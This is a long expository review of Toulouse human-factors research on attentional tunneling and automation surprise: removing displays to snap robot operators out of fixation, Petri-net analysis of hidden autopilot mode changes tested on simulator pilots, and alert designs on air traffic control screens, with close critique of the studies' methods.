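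If this is right, a system might identify vulnerable operators before anything goes wrong, and training in scanning might protect them. But four people are too few for a statistical test, and Dehais and colleagues did not attempt one. They also write in the same paper that the two groups showed a similar pattern during the first three segments. Both statements can be true if the measures rose and fell together at different levels, but four people are weak evidence for that. The benefit of the countermeasure is unlikely to come from an uneven share of good scanners, because in the 2011 paper the control and countermeasure groups did not differ in heart rate or time on the video before the battery failure.

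### Calmer because they had let go

Dehais and colleagues also present the eye and heart measurements as benefits of the countermeasure. The 2011 paper compares the two groups, and the 2012 paper separates those who persisted from those who let go without help:

| During the battery failure | 2011: control (12 people) | 2011: countermeasure (11 people) | 2012: persisted (9 people) | 2012: let go without help (4 people) |
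|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above rest, beats a minute | 11.48 | 1.55 | 16.77 | 3.21 |
| Share of time on the video | 91.13% | 60.05% | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas looked at, out of nine | 4.66 | 7.81 | 3.11 | 7.75 |

The nine areas are eight parts of the screen and a category for everything else. The control group also switched between areas about a third less often than in the previous segment, while the countermeasure group switched more than four times as often.

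The four people who let go without help resembled the countermeasure group on two of the three measures. Their heart rates had nearly returned to the resting level, and they looked at almost eight areas. This suggests that operators are calmer and scan more widely once they notice the fault and give up the joystick, with or without the countermeasure. Ten of the 11 people in the countermeasure group no longer had to steer a robot close to an obstacle while trying to read a sign, so a lower heart rate is to be expected. Dehais and colleagues also expect a switch to manual control to raise stress and workload. The heart and eye data therefore largely reflect the fact that people had stopped driving, and do not show an additional benefit.

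The share of time people spent looking at the video differs more, at 60 percent with the countermeasure and 82 percent for the four who let go on their own. The video was missing for only four of the 50 seconds, so its absence cannot explain the whole gap. The interruption may have continued to affect where people looked after the video returned, but an average from four people could easily be off by that much.

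Regis and colleagues looked for eye measurements that would work on any screen without a map of its displays. During the battery failure, the control group's eyes moved more slowly on average. But the share of time spent in saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes between fixations, did not differ reliably between the groups. They suspect this was because their method counted small and large jumps alike. They also compared whole groups, so the control figures included people who had noticed the failure. Other measures from the same recordings may be useful for triggering a countermeasure automatically.

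Participants' answers after the mission are weak evidence for a similar reason. Everyone in the countermeasure group reported noticing the fault, but a message about it had just filled the main part of their screen. They also all said that the countermeasure had helped, but they had been asked directly whether it had.

### Four changes at once

The countermeasure blanked the video, put a message in the center of the screen, kept it there when the video returned, and stopped the robot. The control group got only three small, silent changes elsewhere on the screen. The experiment shows that the combination works better than those changes, but it cannot show that removing the video was necessary.

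Adding a third group that received the message without losing the video would have settled much of this. In its last three seconds, the countermeasure already showed the text over the live video, and the experimenters could have shown only that to the third group, with the robot stopped. After the Ghost trial, Dehais had proposed testing removal with and without a message in separate groups, but the robot experiment again compared the full countermeasure with no countermeasure.

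There is good reason to think a well-placed message would have been enough for some operators. Anyone steering a robot by its camera has to watch the video. According to Tessier and Dehais, eye recordings show that the operators who persisted had not seen the mode, mission or battery displays. They may have missed the alarms because these were in places where a driver has little reason to look. If so, the designers could have solved the problem by moving the alarms.

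The robot's behavior counts against so simple an explanation. It rolled away whenever the operator released the joystick, and this went on for up to 50 seconds. The operators were surprised and had just learned which displays would explain it, yet the nine in the 2012 paper never looked at the battery display. They kept watching the video after they had good reason to look elsewhere, which attentional tunneling describes well. They might still have read a message placed over the video.

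The most direct evidence that removing the video redirects attention comes from the first second after it disappeared, before any text appeared. Nine of the 11 participants looked away from the blank area within that second. Five looked first at the battery gauge, three at the mission panel and one at the map. To explain this, Dehais and colleagues suggest that the brain actively filters out distractions while a person concentrates on something, and that removing the object of concentration stops the filtering.

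The experiment included no brain measurements to test this, and the participants' training suggests a simpler explanation. They had learned to diagnose faults from the displays around the video. A camera picture that suddenly goes dark looks like a fault, so they may have checked those displays as they had been taught. If so, the blank screen helped by acting as an alarm, and it might not work on operators who know that the interface blanks the video on purpose.

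The same eye movements also complicate the theory that information removal puts the explanation where the operator is already looking. Most of these operators had looked somewhere else at least once by the time the explanation appeared. Some may have understood the situation from the orange battery icon before reading the message. The recordings don't show how much they learned from each, because the message followed after only a second.

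Stopping the robot may have helped as much as what the screen showed. In the control group, the operator and the robot repeatedly took control from each other. The operator let go of the joystick, the robot turned for home, and the operator grabbed the joystick again. In the countermeasure group, the robot stopped for seven seconds, so operators had no movement to correct. That pause alone could have broken the cycle and given them time to look around.

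Blanking the screen was also safe because the robot was stationary and could not hit anything while its operator was unable to see, whereas an aircraft or a car keeps moving. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much removing the video harms the primary task. The right response was to abandon that task, and nobody measured how well people drove or read the target after an interruption. Intrusive alerts can cause such harm. In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, two of the designs tested made users worse at their main task.

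### One failure per person

Each participant experienced only one battery failure, so the experiment could not show how responses might change with repetition. Some control participants might have recognized a second failure without help, and people who had seen the countermeasure several times might have begun to ignore or resent it. Dehais and colleagues cite research by Parasuraman and Manzey on the "first failure" effect, in which operators with competing goals often miss the first failure of an automated system. The robot was working correctly, but its behavior may have looked like a malfunction to the operator.

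The experiment also does not show how the technique performs under different levels of load. Driving the robot and reading the target were demanding, and heart rates rose as the mission went on, but every participant faced the same task. Dehais and colleagues did not compare an easy version with a hard one or ask participants to rate their workload. They attribute the narrowing of attention to stress from the conflict, because heart rates rose between the third and fourth segments while the visual demands stayed the same. That is plausible, but trying to control a robot that keeps driving away is also harder work than steering one that responds to commands.

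Measuring the effect of each part of the countermeasure separately would require many more people. Suppose that a message over the live video persuaded 70 percent of operators to let go, and that blanking the video first raised this to 91 percent, the rate in the 2011 experiment. An experiment would need roughly 55 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Groups that large would be difficult to run with an outdoor robot. Dehais and colleagues attribute their small samples to the number of technicians and engineers needed to prepare the robot and the limited time specialized participants could spare. A simulated robot would be easier to use but less realistic.

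### Persisting without knowing, and persisting anyway

The eight control participants who persisted did not know that the battery was low, whereas the one who persisted in the countermeasure group knew and chose to continue. Both cases look the same to an observer, because the operator keeps hold of the joystick, but they need different remedies.

An operator who has missed the alarms needs to know what is happening, and in this experiment the countermeasure made everyone who received it aware. An operator who knowingly continues disagrees with the system about the risk. Blanking the video again would give that operator no new information, but an estimate of how far the robot could still travel might help. The participant broke the rule by continuing, but may still have judged the battery correctly. An operator may sometimes have good reason to finish a task before obeying an alarm.

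Dehais and colleagues see this participant as a sign that the technique has limits, and compare the case with that of the Ghost pilots who continued their landing despite knowing the danger. In the 2012 paper they also attribute perseveration to commitment, because a goal is harder to give up the longer people have pursued it and the more it matters to them. This explains deliberate persistence better than it explains the behavior of the nine people in that study, who said they did not know there was a reason to stop. Commitment could still have contributed by keeping their eyes on the video.

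The designers could also change who has authority over the robot by preventing the joystick from overriding the return to base when the battery is low. That would bring the robot home whether or not the operator had noticed the alarm, but it would also overrule an operator with a good reason to stay. Dehais and colleagues see a place for automation that overrides people when safety is at stake, as Airbus's protection against stalls does. But they argue that such automation solves little while the operator does not understand what the machine is doing, and they would rather explain the conflict to the operator. They also suggest that a system could detect conflicts and shift authority between operator and machine as the situation changes.

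### A last resort, tested as a first alert

As they did after the Ghost trial, Dehais and colleagues present information removal as a last resort. They would use it only for threats to safety, such as a collision, a fuel problem, a loss of control or landing gear in the wrong position, and only after a reliable analysis of the situation. They consider the technique especially suitable for head-up displays, which project flight information into the pilot's view of the outside world. Pilots using these displays are prone to attentional tunneling, and they can find the same information elsewhere in the cockpit.

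The countermeasure started together with the ordinary alerts, so the experiment did not test it as a last resort. Judging by the control group, about a third of the people who received it would have noticed the fault anyway, and the rest had not yet spent any time fighting the robot. A last resort would have to reach operators who had already ignored several signals and become absorbed in the struggle. The Ghost trial came closer to that situation, and the pilot who had circled the airfield five times noticed none of the countermeasures.

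The experiment also did not test automatic triggering, since a hidden experimenter again chose when to trigger the countermeasure. Dehais and colleagues considered heart rate a poor basis for automating this, since it varies between people, responds to emotion and is hard to interpret over short periods. They had more confidence in eye movements, which can indicate both when an operator is stuck and on which display.

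In the 2012 paper, they announced a replication with smaller indoor robots, more participants and a wider range of conflicts. Neither that replication nor a study that tests the blank screen, the message and the stopped robot separately seems to have appeared by late 2026. Members of the group later tested other designs. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested air traffic controllers with a brief colored flash that tints the whole screen but leaves the information visible underneath.

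## Finding and repairing hidden mode changes in an autopilot

The countermeasures for pilots and robot operators were used after a conflict had begun. Designers can also search the automation's logic for conflicts and remove them before anyone uses the automation. Sergio Pizziol, Catherine Tessier and Frédéric Dehais developed a way to do this for autopilots. They looked for moments when the autopilot changes mode without the pilot knowing, and tested the method's predictions on pilots in a simulator.

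*Study of pupil diameter and eye movements to enhance flight safety* (Peysakhovich, 2016), a doctoral thesis from the same group, describes a fatal accident involving such a change. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty radio altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet. As a result, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, changed mode. The crew had a high workload at that moment and did not notice. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing nine people.

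### One token for the autopilot and one for the pilot

A Petri net is a diagram of the states a system can be in and the changes between them. Circles, called places, stand for the states, and bars, called transitions, stand for the changes. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to other places. A token in a place means the system is in that state. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds a token and the event attached to the transition occurs. Firing removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places that the transition's arrows lead to. A transition is dead if it can no longer fire.

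Pizziol and colleagues use two tokens for each part of the autopilot's state. One marks the state the autopilot is really in, and the other marks the state the pilot has grounds to believe it is in. They call this second state the pilot's "objective situation awareness" because they infer it from events rather than guessing what the pilot is thinking. The pilot's token moves when the pilot gives a command, or when the autopilot signals a change and the pilot perceives the signal.

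Suppose an autopilot can fly level or climb, and the pilot can order a climb with a knob. In the diagram, the order is a shared transition. It needs the autopilot's token and the pilot's token to be in "level" and moves both to "climb". If the autopilot can also start climbing by itself, and does so without the pilot noticing, only the autopilot's token moves. The shared transition is then dead, because one of the two tokens it needs is no longer in "level".

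The underlying problem is a mismatch between the two tokens. Searching for mismatches directly would require listing every combination of states that ought not to occur, which Pizziol and colleagues considered hardly possible. Software can instead find dead transitions from the structure of the diagram, without interpreting the labels. The designers then check whether the surrounding part of the diagram matches a known pattern of conflict.

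The pilot can often still turn a cockpit knob when its transition is dead, but sometimes the block is real. In their diagram of the MD-88 case, Pizziol and colleagues showed that reaching the target altitude could no longer trigger any change in the autopilot.

### An autopilot that climbs to slow down

To try the method, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot that, according to Peysakhovich, copied poor features of several civil aircraft. Under one of its rules, if the aircraft comes within 5 knots of its upper speed limit while level or descending, the autopilot makes it climb at 1,000 feet per minute to slow it down. The vertical speed on the primary flight display, the pilot's main instrument screen, then turns red and no longer matches the value the pilot selected.

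The tokens move as follows when the aircraft is flying level and gets too close to the limit:

| Event | Autopilot's tokens | Pilot's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot has selected level flight | Normal speed, level | Normal speed, level |
| The speed comes within 5 knots of the limit | Near overspeed, level | Normal speed, level |
| The autopilot starts to climb | Near overspeed, climb | Normal speed, level |

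After the last step, the pilot believes the aircraft is level. The shared transition from "level" to "climb" is dead, because the autopilot has already left "level".

The analysis found two other conflicts with the same pattern. In one, the aircraft exceeds its speed limit and the autopilot disconnects, but the overspeed alarm suppresses the disconnection alarm, as in an incident from Dehais's 2005 paper. The autopilot is off, but the pilot's token still marks it as on.

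The other conflict arises from two rules together. The first calls for a climb when the descending aircraft nears its speed limit. But the pilot has set a target altitude below the aircraft, and the second rule levels the aircraft off whenever the target and the vertical speed contradict each other. The aircraft therefore flies level while the pilot's token remains in "descent".

Pizziol and colleagues also describe two variants of the pattern. In one, the pilot orders a change and both tokens move, but the autopilot then cancels the order by returning unannounced to its previous state. The pilot's token stays in the new state, so the transition for giving the order again is dead.

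The other variant is a side effect, in which one command changes two settings and the pilot knows about only one of the changes. For example, an input to the lateral guidance may also change the vertical guidance, much like the new waypoint in another of the 2005 incidents. In the diagram, both tokens move for the setting the pilot meant to change, but only the autopilot's token moves for the other setting.

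### Ten pilots meet the three conflicts

Pizziol and colleagues put all three conflicts into a 15-minute flight in a motion simulator to see what pilots would do, which a diagram cannot show. The ten participants were general aviation pilots, who fly light aircraft. They had 55 to 12,000 hours of flying experience, and 10 to 1,000 hours of experience with automated flight decks.

The pilots knew they would face abnormal situations. They studied the autopilot's logic in a 20-minute tutorial and had to recall it correctly at least twice. They then trained in the simulator for an hour. At the end, the experimenters triggered the climb near the speed limit, the automatic disconnection and the leveling-off caused by contradictory settings. The pilots had to explain each one and recover from it.

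The test flight took off from Toulouse-Blagnac. A simulated controller told the pilot to accelerate to 176 knots and, shortly afterward, to level off immediately because another aircraft was flying 600 feet above. The speed limit after takeoff was 180 knots, so 176 was close enough to trigger the unwanted climb. Later, just below a target altitude of 11,000 feet, a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its speed limit and the autopilot disconnected. The blocked descent came last, when the controller asked for a higher speed while the aircraft was descending.

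| Conflict | Pilots who faced it | Noticed it during the flight | Solved it | Time to first useful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted climb | 9 | 2 | 1 | 9 seconds (one pilot) |
| Disconnection | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 to 37 seconds |
| Blocked descent | 9 | 8 | 1 | 25 to 40 seconds (three pilots) |

The figures in the paper's summary differ slightly from the experimenters' coding of the flights. According to the summary, eight pilots missed the unwanted climb and every pilot noticed the blocked descent. According to the coding, one of those eight noticed the climb and one pilot missed the blocked descent. In the debriefing, all eight said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the climb.

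The unwanted climb led to a potential collision. Pilots explained that they had been busy entering the controller's instructions on the autopilot's control panel. They were counted as solving the conflict if they stayed within 100 feet of the altitude at which they should have leveled off, which kept them 500 feet from the other aircraft. At 1,000 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs 100 feet in six seconds. The one pilot who succeeded took nine seconds to act, which was presumably soon enough because the climb built up gradually. Another pilot avoided the conflict by reducing speed before it could arise.

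All ten pilots noticed the disconnection, apparently from the altimeter rather than the alarm. They said they had been watching the altimeter as the aircraft approached its target altitude and had seen the reading continue to rise. They only had to press the autopilot button to recover, but half took 18 seconds or longer to make a useful response. Late reactions do not explain every failure, because two of the three pilots who overshot by more than 500 feet had made a relevant response within nine seconds.

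During the blocked descent, most pilots saw that something was wrong but could not work out what. Only one said afterward that he had understood it. The others thought the autopilot had failed. They had practiced the two rules behind this conflict less than about an hour before, but the training list does not include their combination.

### What the result validates

Pizziol and colleagues set a low bar for confirming their hypothesis, requiring only that a predicted conflict occur and that some pilots fail to solve it. All three predictions met that standard. The failures are striking because the pilots had just been trained on the autopilot, which makes poor knowledge of its rules a less convincing explanation than it would be for untrained pilots.

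The flight included no automatic mode changes that the analysis had classed as harmless, so it could not show whether the method separates dangerous changes from safe ones. Pizziol and colleagues write that the method produces no false positives, by which they mean only that each conflict it finds *may* remain unsolved. They do not guarantee that it finds every conflict.

The method also cannot rank conflicts by danger. All three conflicts match the same pattern, but seven of ten pilots solved the disconnection and only one of nine solved each of the other two. In a statistical test on the eight pilots who faced all three, the probability of differences this large arising by chance was about 0.04. Three of those eight solved none of the conflicts.

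The reasons for the differences are less clear. The unwanted climb came during a busy phase of flight and the disconnection during a quiet one, but every pilot met the conflicts in the same order. The only evidence of workload is what the pilots said in the debriefing. The paper also gives no separate scores for the pilots' other tasks, such as programming the autopilot and reading back the controller's instructions. Pizziol and colleagues recommend testing each conflict at different levels of workload.

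The main limitation is that every pilot flew with the same flawed autopilot. The experiment found problems worth repairing, but it did not test a repaired version, so it does not show how much a new mode logic or a better display would have helped.

### Whose picture of the autopilot?

The computer scientist John Rushby had already analyzed the MD-88 case with a different method. He described both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model of how it works as sets of states and the changes between them. A technique called model checking then searches the possible sequences of events for any that make the two descriptions diverge. Each such sequence is a potential automation surprise, and designers can use it to decide what to change in the system, its displays or the training.

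Pizziol and colleagues object that this requires assuming what the pilot believes. Their own method does not need a description of the pilot's misconceptions, but it does assume that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic and understands every message. It also depends on the designers' judgment of which messages the pilot will perceive. All three mode changes in the simulator produced some feedback, such as the red vertical speed, but the designers assumed that pilots would miss it.

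The simulator flights contradicted both assumptions. Every pilot noticed the effect of the disconnection, although the diagram left the pilot's token in "on". In the blocked descent, pilots noticed the change but misinterpreted it as a failure. The diagram cannot represent this mistake because it treats every change a pilot perceives as one the pilot understands. Rushby's method can represent it if someone includes it in the mental model. Training materials and human-factors specialists can help identify such misconceptions, but the model will still omit any that nobody thought of.

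The Petri-net method is thus better for finding changes that a pilot might not know about, while model checking is better for finding the consequences of a particular misunderstanding. A designer could use both. The results of either method depend on how well the diagram matches the real autopilot, and Pizziol and colleagues tried their method on a system simpler than an airliner's.

They also proposed a way to allow for missed and misunderstood messages. When the autopilot announces a change, the software would keep open three possibilities instead of simply moving the pilot's token to the new state: the pilot understood the message, missed it or misread it. If the pilot later did something that looked like an error, the software would search for an earlier message that, if missed, would make the action reasonable. In the MD-88 case, for example, selecting a constant rate of climb would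 make sense if the pilot had not seen the switch to the capture mode.

### Searching without finding

Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015), in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, returned to the blocked descent with 16 pilots from the aerospace school in Toulouse, this time recording where the pilots looked. According to Peysakhovich, who analyzed the eye movements, the participants had between 55 and 9,000 hours of flying experience and received much the same autopilot training as those in the earlier study. The ten-minute flight included only one conflict. At 9,000 feet, the controller told the pilots to accelerate to 325 knots and descend because another aircraft was approaching at their altitude. The aircraft leveled off instead.

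Fourteen of the 16 pilots noticed the abnormal behavior, but only seven understood it and began the right recovery within the 30 seconds they had to avoid the other aircraft. Those seven took 18 seconds on average, even though they only had to select a lower speed with a knob.

More pilots solved the conflict than in the earlier study, where one of nine did. The time limit was about the same in both studies, because an aircraft that should be descending at 1,000 feet per minute is 500 feet too high after 30 seconds. But the groups were small, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18 percent of the time. The pilots in the earlier study had also faced two other conflicts by then, so the results do not show that one group was more skilled.

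The eye movements give a better idea of what the pilots were doing. Peysakhovich compared the 15 seconds after the conflict began with 15 seconds of ordinary flying two minutes earlier. During the conflict, the pilots made more saccades and more short fixations of 80 to 120 milliseconds, and fewer long ones of 240 to 260 milliseconds. Short fixations suggest searching for information, and long ones suggest processing it. Peysakhovich combined the measures into a ratio of searching to processing, which was about five times higher during the conflict.

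That ratio needs confirmation with new data. Peysakhovich tested many durations, kept those that differed between the two periods, then used them to compare the same two periods, which favors a large difference. In a later experiment with airline crews who had to abort a landing, he selected different durations: 40 to 80 milliseconds for short fixations and 340 to 500 for long ones. A system that used eye movements to detect surprise would need a definition of short and long fixations that did not have to be adjusted for every situation.

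Even so, the surprised pilots behaved very differently from the robot operators, who kept watching the video and looked at fewer displays. The pilots seem to have disengaged from their task and started looking for an explanation. Hiding a display would do little to help them and might remove information they need. A stronger alert might have helped the two pilots who noticed nothing, but seven others noticed the problem and still did not solve it in time.

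### Changing the logic or explaining it

In their 2012 paper on the MD-88, Pizziol and colleagues described two ways to repair a hidden mode change. Designers can prevent the autopilot from making the change alone, so that the pilot and the autopilot always change state together. They can also make the autopilot inform the pilot, but this is less reliable because a person can miss or misinterpret the message. In 2014, Pizziol and colleagues added recurrent training to complement these two repairs.

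The three simulator conflicts need different repairs. A better message might not have prevented the unwanted climb, because the pilots were looking at the control panel and had only seconds to respond. Changing the logic looks more promising. The autopilot could have warned the pilot as soon as he selected 176 knots, since that speed was already inside the margin that triggers a climb. If the autopilot must announce the climb, the message would be better on the control panel than at the top of the primary flight display, where airliners usually show their modes. A pilot programming the autopilot sees the top of that display only in peripheral vision.

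Designers cannot remove the disconnection in the same way because, as Pizziol and colleagues point out, no autopilot can control an aircraft beyond its flight limits. But designers can change how the pilot finds out about the disconnection. The human-factors researcher Eric Geiselman and his colleagues consider sudden disconnection a design flaw that creates unnecessary emergencies. In *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013), Geiselman compares it to a pilot who suddenly throws up his hands and blurts to the copilot, "Your Plane!" According to AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign*, the group wants the autopilot to get the pilot's acknowledgment before it disengages, whereas current designs warn the pilot only afterward.

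This proposal is based on accidents, including crashes in 2009, rather than on a test. It would work best when the aircraft approaches a limit gradually, because a jet stream can push an aircraft over its speed limit before anyone can acknowledge a message. The designers would also have to decide what the autopilot should do if the pilot did not reply. A more modest repair would let the disconnection alarm sound after the overspeed alarm instead of suppressing it. The simulator pilots noticed the problem without that alarm, but they happened to be watching the altimeter.

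An explanation seems most useful for the blocked descent, because pilots noticed it but did not understand it. Pizziol and colleagues suggest that software could trace the events that led to the mode change and display a message such as "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent," but they did not test this. The message gives the cause but not the solution, which is to select a lower speed. Since the Ghost pilots responded better to instructions than to warnings, a message that began with "Reduce speed" might work better.

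Other research also suggests that pilots under time pressure need to know what to do before they know why. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) observed pilots handling disturbances to their flight path in a simulator of a highly automated flight deck. The design of the feedback delayed detection, which made the disturbances more serious. Pilots seldom diagnosed the cause, partly for lack of knowledge and partly for lack of time, but overall they completed the flight successfully. Trippe and Mauro add that crews do not always have to return to manual flying to recover from a surprise. In the blocked descent, for example, the pilot could keep the autopilot on and turn a single knob.

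The autopilot already holds the information needed for such an explanation, which is the rule it has just applied. Deciding when to display the explanation is harder. The 2015 paper by Dehais and colleagues has "real-time solutions" in its subtitle, and the group had wanted since 2005 to detect conflicts during flight. The doctoral thesis *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* develops the uncertain version of the Petri net for this purpose, along with a check of how far an operator's actions can be undone. Such software could show messages only to pilots who seem to have missed a change, but its estimate of what they knew would sometimes be wrong. Explaining every automatic change would avoid that error but give pilots more messages to read during the busiest parts of a flight.

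## Alerts on air traffic control and surveillance screens

Every message an interface adds takes some attention away from the user's current task. The trials with pilots and with the robot showed little about this distraction, because the right response in both was to abandon that task. An air traffic controller who receives an alert about two aircraft still has to look after all the others, so researchers in Toulouse and Quebec have used simulated radar screens to measure how well people notice an alert and how it affects the rest of their work.

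The most urgent alert on a French controller's radar screen warns that two aircraft are too close. The word "ALRT" blinks in red on the aircraft's label, but controllers sometimes fail to respond to it. According to Saint-Lot and colleagues, the human factors group of a French safety board looked at several such events in 2013, named lapses of attention as a possible cause, and recommended a better design for the most critical alarms.

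### Five ways to mark an aircraft

*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, a 2014 study by Jean-Paul Imbert and colleagues, compared five notification designs in a radar simulation called LABY. The simulation has the same labels and menus as a real controller's screen but a much simpler task. The user steers one aircraft along a winding corridor by entering the required altitudes and directions. Entering a value takes about three seconds, and the user has about nine seconds on average before the aircraft leaves that part of the corridor.

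Other aircraft stood still around the screen, and occasionally one showed an alert, which the user acknowledged by clicking on that aircraft. Every alert appeared at least 19 centimeters from the guided aircraft, where people see color poorly, and stayed for about 20 seconds unless the user clicked sooner.

The 30 participants worked for the French civil aviation research center. Five were controllers, and most of the others were engineers who knew controllers' work and screens well. Each participant received 40 alerts in about 20 minutes, eight of each design, in random order.

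| Design | What the user sees | Missed, out of 240 | Response | Accuracy in guiding the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static text | An orange-red word on the label | 20 | Slow | Higher |
| Blinking text | A colored word that blinks once a second | 21 | Slow | Higher |
| Moving box | The word "ALRT" and four yellow chevrons that pulse around the label | 0 | Fast | Higher |
| Converging circles | Circles that shrink from the guided aircraft onto the one with the alert | 0 | Fastest | Lower |
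| Fading | Everything except the aircraft with the alert goes dark, and that aircraft vibrates | 0 | Fastest | Lower |

Participants took more than twice as long to acknowledge the two text designs as the three moving ones, a difference of about three seconds. The eye tracker showed that the moving designs drew people's eyes sooner, but that people spent about the same time looking at the alert itself with all five designs.

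The two text designs, static for minor warnings and blinking for urgent alerts, had been in operational use since 1999. Participants missed the blinking text as often as the static text. Imbert and colleagues point out that the blinking affected only a small part of the label and that red is harder than yellow to see at the edge of vision. The moving box was larger, yellow, and jerky. Because all three features changed together, the experiment cannot show which one made the difference.

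### What the fading screen cost

Imbert and colleagues based the fading design on information removal, but darkened the rest of the screen instead of blanking it. The fade took 0.3 seconds, and the aircraft with the alert then vibrated for about 2.5 seconds. The rest of the screen stayed dark until the user clicked on that aircraft or 20 seconds had passed.

Nobody missed an alert of this kind, but participants guided their own aircraft less accurately than with either text design or the moving box. Accuracy was also lower with the converging circles than with static text, though the difference was too small to be reliable. Accuracy was between 75 and 90 percent across the five designs. More than half of the instructions for the guided aircraft came while no alert was on the screen, but Imbert and colleagues report accuracy only by alert design, so their figures rank the designs but don't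 show how much alerts reduce accuracy in general.

Part of the harm may come from the instructions. The experimenters told participants to acknowledge an alert as soon as they noticed it, even halfway through entering a value. Participants who noticed a text alert three seconds late had often finished the entry, but those whose screen went dark had to stop partway through. However, participants noticed the moving box almost as quickly as the dark screen and lost no accuracy, so noticing the alert early cannot fully explain the harm.

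A more likely reason is that the circles and the fading disturb the part of the screen where the user is working. The circles start at the aircraft the user is guiding, and the fading darkens that aircraft. The moving box stays around the label of the other aircraft, so the user can finish an entry before turning to it. For this reason, Imbert and colleagues advise designers to confine any animation to the label.

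Researchers divide the time lost to an interruption into two parts. The interruption lag is the time from the alert until the user leaves the primary task to deal with it. The resumption lag is the time the user then needs to get back into the primary task. An alert can shorten the interruption lag but lengthen the resumption lag, for instance by pulling people away before they have memorized what they were doing.

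Saint-Lot and colleagues cite the 2014 comparison as evidence that information removal does this. The comparison supports the first half of the claim better than the second, because Imbert and colleagues timed how quickly participants clicked on the alert but not how quickly they returned to the guided aircraft. Participants said in the debriefing that resuming the task after the fading was difficult and slow. The lower accuracy fits that account, but it could equally reflect entries that people abandoned or could not see properly.

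Participants called the fading design extremely intrusive, objected that it interrupted work that might matter more than the alert, and wondered what would happen if two alerts came at once. It is the only one of the five designs that "seems unusable" in air traffic control, according to the summary of their comments. Imbert and colleagues would keep it for absolute emergencies, but they point out that in the clearest emergency, an imminent collision, the collision-avoidance system on board is already instructing the pilots. A drastic alert on the ground would have to come some tens of seconds earlier, when the controller still needs to see the other traffic.

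They found a more practical use for the circles. In some French centers, controllers can shift the radar picture toward the next sector, which pushes part of their own sector off the screen. Circles could still point toward a label in the hidden part, where a box around the label would be useless.

### The moving box at two speeds

The comparison did not show whether the moving box would keep its advantage if people treated alerts as secondary or if the work became harder. Giraudet, Imbert and colleagues (2015), in *The neuroergonomic evaluation of human machine interface design in air traffic control*, tested both with 36 students at Université Laval in Quebec. Half of them saw the blinking text and half saw the moving box. This time guiding the aircraft was the main task, although students also lost points for missed alerts. Each student completed two slow runs, with an alert every 17 seconds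 on average, and two fast runs, with an alert every 12 seconds.

The students detected 99.8 percent of the alerts with the moving box and 95.7 percent with the blinking text. Each student received 136 alerts, so those with the moving box missed almost none and those with the blinking text missed about six. Higher speed did not affect detection with the moving box, but with the blinking text detection fell from roughly 98 percent to 93 percent. Students rated the fast runs as more demanding, so the higher speed did increase their load. The two groups guided the aircraft equally well at either speed.

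Giraudet and colleagues also tested whether an easier visual alert leaves people more attention for sounds. While steering, the students listened to tones and pressed a button whenever they heard a rare high one. Electrodes recorded the P300, an electrical brain response that appears roughly a third to half a second after a sound the listener is waiting for and usually shrinks when another task takes up attention.

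The response to the tones averaged 4.6 microvolts when the students only listened to them. During the radar task, it averaged 3.4 microvolts in the group with the moving box and 1.9 in the group with the blinking text. Giraudet and colleagues infer that the better alert, the moving box, freed attention for hearing.

That inference is weaker than the detection result. The size of the P300 varies from person to person, and the two groups consisted of different people. Giraudet and colleagues recorded every student's response to the tones alone but report it only for all 36 together, so the group with the moving box may have had larger responses to begin with. The difference was also barely significant (p = 0.048). Both groups pressed the button for about 95 percent of the high tones, and their workload ratings were similar.

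### A red flash that hides nothing

Red Alert, a design that Saint-Lot and colleagues tested in 2020, was meant to be as effective as the fading screen without hiding information. When a conflict alert appears, an orange-red layer covers the entire screen for 0.3 seconds at 15 percent opacity, so every label remains readable. The usual blinking text also appears on the aircraft. The designers gave the flash the same color as the text, hoping to prepare the eye to find the text. Red Alert is a countermeasure only in the broad sense, since it removes no information.

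The participants were 22 working controllers with an average of 15 years' experience. Saint-Lot and colleagues gave them a harder version of LABY, in which they had to merge several streams of arriving aircraft onto one runway, keep the aircraft apart and give them altitudes for the approach. Each controller completed two 15-minute scenarios, one with the flash and one without, and received six alerts in each. For each alert, they had to click on the aircraft and then resolve the conflict. Nobody told them about the flash beforehand.

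| | Without the flash | With the flash |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts detected | 57.9% | 69.4% |
| Average response time | 9.7 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

The gain in detection is about 0.7 of an alert in a scenario with six alerts, but the reported test result is compatible with a true gain of anything from almost zero to about 1.4 alerts. The evidence for the improvement in response time is slightly stronger.

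Controllers rated their workload the same in both scenarios, which is unsurprising because the screen was red for less than two seconds of the 15 minutes of heavy traffic they were rating. Their guidance of the aircraft did not differ reliably either, which Saint-Lot and colleagues contrast with the harm done by the fading screen. This is encouraging, but an experiment with 22 participants could have missed a moderate loss of performance. The experiment also did not include the fading screen, so the two designs have never been compared under the same conditions.

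The most alarming result is that experienced controllers missed 42 percent of the alerts shown without the flash, in the design they use at work. Participants in the 2014 study missed only 9 percent of the blinking alerts, but those alerts appeared about every 30 seconds and had priority over everything else. In 2020 an alert appeared every two and a half minutes, in traffic that Saint-Lot and colleagues had designed to absorb the controllers' attention. The 9 percent figure therefore probably understates how often busy people miss a rare alert, though neither simulation can be used to estimate the rate in a real control room.

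### Did understanding the flash help?

In the interview afterward, 11 of the 22 controllers said they had understood what the flash was for. The other 11 had seen it but thought it was a fault in the software or the screen, or a deliberate attempt to distract them and add to their stress. With the flash, the first group detected 91.7 percent of the alerts and the second group detected 47.0 percent. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that the flash works very well for people who understand it and that controllers therefore need training.

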